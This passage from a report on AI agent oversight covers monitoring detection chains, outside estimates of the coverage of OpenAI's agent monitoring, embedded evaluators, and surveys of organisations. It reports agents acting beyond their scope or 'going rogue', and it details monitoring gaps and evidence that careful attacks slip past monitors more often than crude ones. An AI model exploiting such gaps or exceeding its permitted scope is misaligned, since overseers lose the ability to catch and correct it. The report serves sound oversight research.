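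However, METR took no payment apart from the credits, and OpenAI supplied much more data when the investigators asked for it. The published findings are unflattering to OpenAI. The investigators also state that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

The report is good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but it provides no evidence of how well OpenAI responded, because the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its repairs and the later break-in to its infrastructure. OpenAI is therefore still the only source for when its staff received alerts and stopped the runs.

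### What a company must publish about its monitoring

Outsiders could judge a company's monitoring if the company published the right figures. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends that companies report how much of their agents' output they monitor in each type of deployment, what share of synthetic attacks reaches human reviewers, what share of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. Synthetic attacks are transcripts that testers have written to contain harmful behaviour, and the study also recommends that companies make them resemble real attacks.

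An attack can drop out at several points before anyone acts on it. The recommendations therefore form a chain, which is easier to follow if the monitor's first flag and the later filters have separate steps:

detection = coverage × share flagged × share reaching a person × share escalated

| Step | What it measures | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Harmful runs that the monitor sees | 95% |
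| Flagging | Those runs that the monitor flags | 90% |
| Reaching a person | Flagged runs that later filters pass on | 80% |
| Escalation | Runs that a reviewer recognises as harmful and reports | 90% |

The result is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 62%. The company therefore fails to act on nearly four in ten harmful runs, even though each step succeeds at least 80% of the time. Extending coverage to 100% would raise the total only to 65%, whereas improving the filters so that they forwarded 95% of flagged attacks would raise it to 73%.

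If a company publishes only the first two figures, outsiders can tell that it detects at most 86% of harmful runs, but the true share could be far lower. GovAI found this problem at Anthropic, which reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks but not how many of those attacks survived the later filters.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), gives figures that indicate how much the filters discard. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The monitors flag only one or two of every thousand transcripts, so people read about 0.0001% of all transcripts or less. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's figures that its monitor sent between 0.001% and 0.01% of coding trajectories for review.

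Such small shares do not show that the monitoring fails. If a week's flags include three serious cases and the filters reliably place them among the 50, people see all three. If the filters chose at random, each case would have a one in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. Only a test with synthetic attacks can show where a company lies between these extremes. The manufacturer has an easier task, because a clerk who reads five of the day's 200 invoice runs reviews 2.5% of them.

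Using coverage of activity in the chain assumes that harmful runs are as common in unmonitored activity as in monitored activity. But agents with unusual setups may be both harder to monitor and more likely to misbehave. If half of all harmful runs occurred in the unmonitored 5% of activity, the company in the example would detect 32% of harmful runs instead of 62%.

Alerts also have to arrive in time to stop the payments. If 70% of the manufacturer's escalated alerts arrived before the payments went out at 4 p.m., a 62% detection rate would prevent only 43% of the losses.

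The choice of synthetic attacks can distort the result even more. Before an agent is deployed, testers have no examples of the harm it will cause, so they have to invent some. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) examines this with a monitor that OpenAI formerly used in production, keeping the agent and monitor fixed and measuring how the share of missed attacks varies with the attacking agent's behaviour. In the example above, suppose the monitor flags 90% of crude attacks but only 50% of careful ones. Switching from crude to careful attacks then lowers overall detection from 62% to 34%. A company should therefore publish the kinds of attack it used alongside its detection rates.

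### Independent estimates of OpenAI's coverage

Coverage is the only step in the chain that outsiders have estimated themselves. In the three-week exercise that Rein and Kaufman describe, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had access to OpenAI's code, internal documents and monitor configuration. One of their main tasks was to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results, and *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) specifies which activity each estimate covers.

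| Who estimated it | Activity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March | Internal coding agents | Over 99.9% |
| METR and Redwood, July | Internal use of Codex | 99.2% eligible for monitoring |
| METR and Redwood, July | Agents that reach strong models through OpenAI's Responses API, a general interface for software | Roughly 75% to 94% eligible |
| METR and Redwood, July | Reinforcement learning runs | Not covered when the exercise began |

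OpenAI's figure and the outsiders' figures are compatible because they cover different months and partly different activity. For coding agents, however, the outsiders' estimate of unmonitored activity is at least eight times OpenAI's. The wider estimate includes agents that OpenAI's March figure left out, and up to a quarter of their activity may have gone unmonitored.

Cross reports that a fault probably left about 10% of the eligible Codex activity unmonitored between May and July. With 99.2% of activity eligible, OpenAI therefore probably monitored about 89% of Codex activity in that period (0.992 × 0.9). OpenAI's staff found the fault before the outsiders' visit and repaired it during the visit.

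The range from 75% to 94% is wide for people with access to the code, which suggests that OpenAI had no ready count of everything its agents did. METR recommends keeping such a count and comparing it with the monitor's log. A small company can do a simple version of this by comparing the log with its bill from the model provider. If the provider charges the manufacturer for 44,000 requests in a month and the log contains 41,000, about 7% of the agent's requests went unmonitored, and the manufacturer should find out which ones.

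Other results favoured OpenAI. The evaluators confirmed that the monitor saw nearly everything the agent saw, and according to OpenAI's data the monitor failed on fewer than 0.2% of requests. OpenAI says it has since repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked the repairs. The estimates also predate the stricter monitoring rule that OpenAI introduced in August.

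The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report on this exercise but published only a short summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details. According to Cross, the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, although they had been able to do so in some earlier evaluations.

### Making outside inspection routine

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators should work inside AI developers continuously, with the same access as employees who assess similar risks. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. They would take serious unresolved problems to the company's board, and in the worst cases to a government body.

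This would address several weaknesses of the 2026 exercises. Evaluators who stayed could test whether a repair worked, and a company could not limit them to one week in July. But evaluators who work beside the same people for years may become reluctant to criticise them. Charnock and colleagues want contracts to guarantee the evaluators' independence. Developers worry about their trade secrets and the time their staff would spend on inspections.

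The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly committed to hosting such evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised an ongoing arrangement. These promises are a good sign but not yet evidence of better monitoring. Illinois's SB 315 requires large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. An annual audit can check whether a company follows its stated procedures, but an agent's model, tools and permissions may change many times between audits.

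### Surveys of ordinary organisations

Several surveys from the second half of 2026 suggest that many organisations let agents act without approval. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers. Over half said their AI could act on its own, and 87% saw a gap in their controls. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey in which 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off.

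The 70% figure would include the manufacturer even if it held every change of bank details for approval, because its agent still enters invoices without approval. It would be more useful to know which actions need approval. Plumb (2026) reports in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* that the news site VentureBeat asked something closer to this. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, 56% said in August that they let some changes to live systems go ahead on the basis of automated tests alone, or were preparing to allow this within a year, down from 75% in July.

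A fall of 19 percentage points in one month is surprisingly large. News of the Hugging Face breach may have made companies more cautious, but the two surveys may also have reached different kinds of organisation. The 56% also includes companies that only plan to allow such changes, so it is an upper limit on current practice.

Answers about monitoring vary even more. Zorz reports that 49% of organisations can audit every action their agents take. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (2026) reports that only 12.5% of organisations in a Salt Security survey fully tracked their agents' actions. Some of the difference may come from the wording, because a company with complete logs can audit every action even if nobody is following what its agents do. Salt Security also has an interest in the result, since it sells security software and benefits if companies believe their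 controls are poor.

The same Salt Security survey found that 17.5% of organisations could interrupt an agent automatically. The others may still be able to stop one manually, for example by having an administrator withdraw its password. Whether a manual stop is fast enough for a payments agent may depend on the time of day.

Many organisations also report that agents have misbehaved. The research firm EMA found that 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). In Salt Security's survey, 49.8% reported or suspected unauthorised operations. More than half of UK firms said an agent had "gone rogue" in a way that affected their business or customers (Cawley, 2026, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*). The UK survey appears to come from Dataiku, which sells software for building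 and managing AI.

These figures are roughly consistent, but they are almost useless for estimating how often agents fail. If a company runs 100 agents and each has a 1% chance of overstepping its limits during the year, the company has a 63% chance of at least one case (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). It would probably answer yes, even though 99 of its agents might have behaved perfectly. "Gone rogue" could also mean anything from a wrong refund to a deleted database. Companies that don't monitor their agents can truthfully report that they have seen no misbehaviour, even if some occurred.

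Survey respondents can describe only the agents they know about. An IT director may say that the company tracks every agent without knowing that the sales department has connected one to its mailbox. A survey would be more reliable if interviewers picked one agent, asked to see its entry in the company's inventory and its latest test results, and timed how long staff take to suspend it in a drill.

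### Hospitals, banks and small firms

AI developers are unlike most organisations in some respects. They can inspect a model's internal activity and retrain it, and their agents have unusually wide access. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August. The misbehaviour rates these companies publish are a poor guide to how often an agent that books appointments or processes invoices will misbehave. The methods for measuring coverage and detection carry over much better, because they need only logs and planted cases.

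A large bank is probably the organisation most like an AI developer. BNY has 20,000 employees building agents, so it would find it hard even to count all the agent activity and could easily overestimate its coverage, as OpenAI seems to have done. Banks have one advantage, which is that their supervisors already send examiners to work on site. Charnock and colleagues cite banking as a precedent for their proposal. An examiner could ask a bank for its detection chain during an ordinary inspection, although few examiners may yet know how to judge the synthetic attacks.

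In a hospital, the last step of the chain may be the weakest, because a reviewer needs clinical knowledge to see that an agent has sent a referral to the wrong department, and the harm may take weeks to appear. Unlike the manufacturer, which can plant a forged letter, the hospital cannot plant a false test result in a real patient's record, because a doctor might act on it. It would have to use invented patients in a separate copy of the system, where reviewers may guess that they are being tested. Outside evaluators would also need access to confidential medical records, so they could not work on the same terms as METR did at OpenAI.

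The manufacturer can't afford three weeks of expert red-teaming, but it can ask its agent's vendor for the figures that GovAI recommends. For its most dangerous action, changing bank details, it can also have software hold every change until a clerk has telephoned the supplier. If there is no other route into the register, the rates for coverage, flagging and reaching a person are then all close to 100%, and detection depends almost entirely on the clerk. If the clerk catches 80% of the forgeries, the manufacturer does better than the 62% in the example and catches them before any money leaves.
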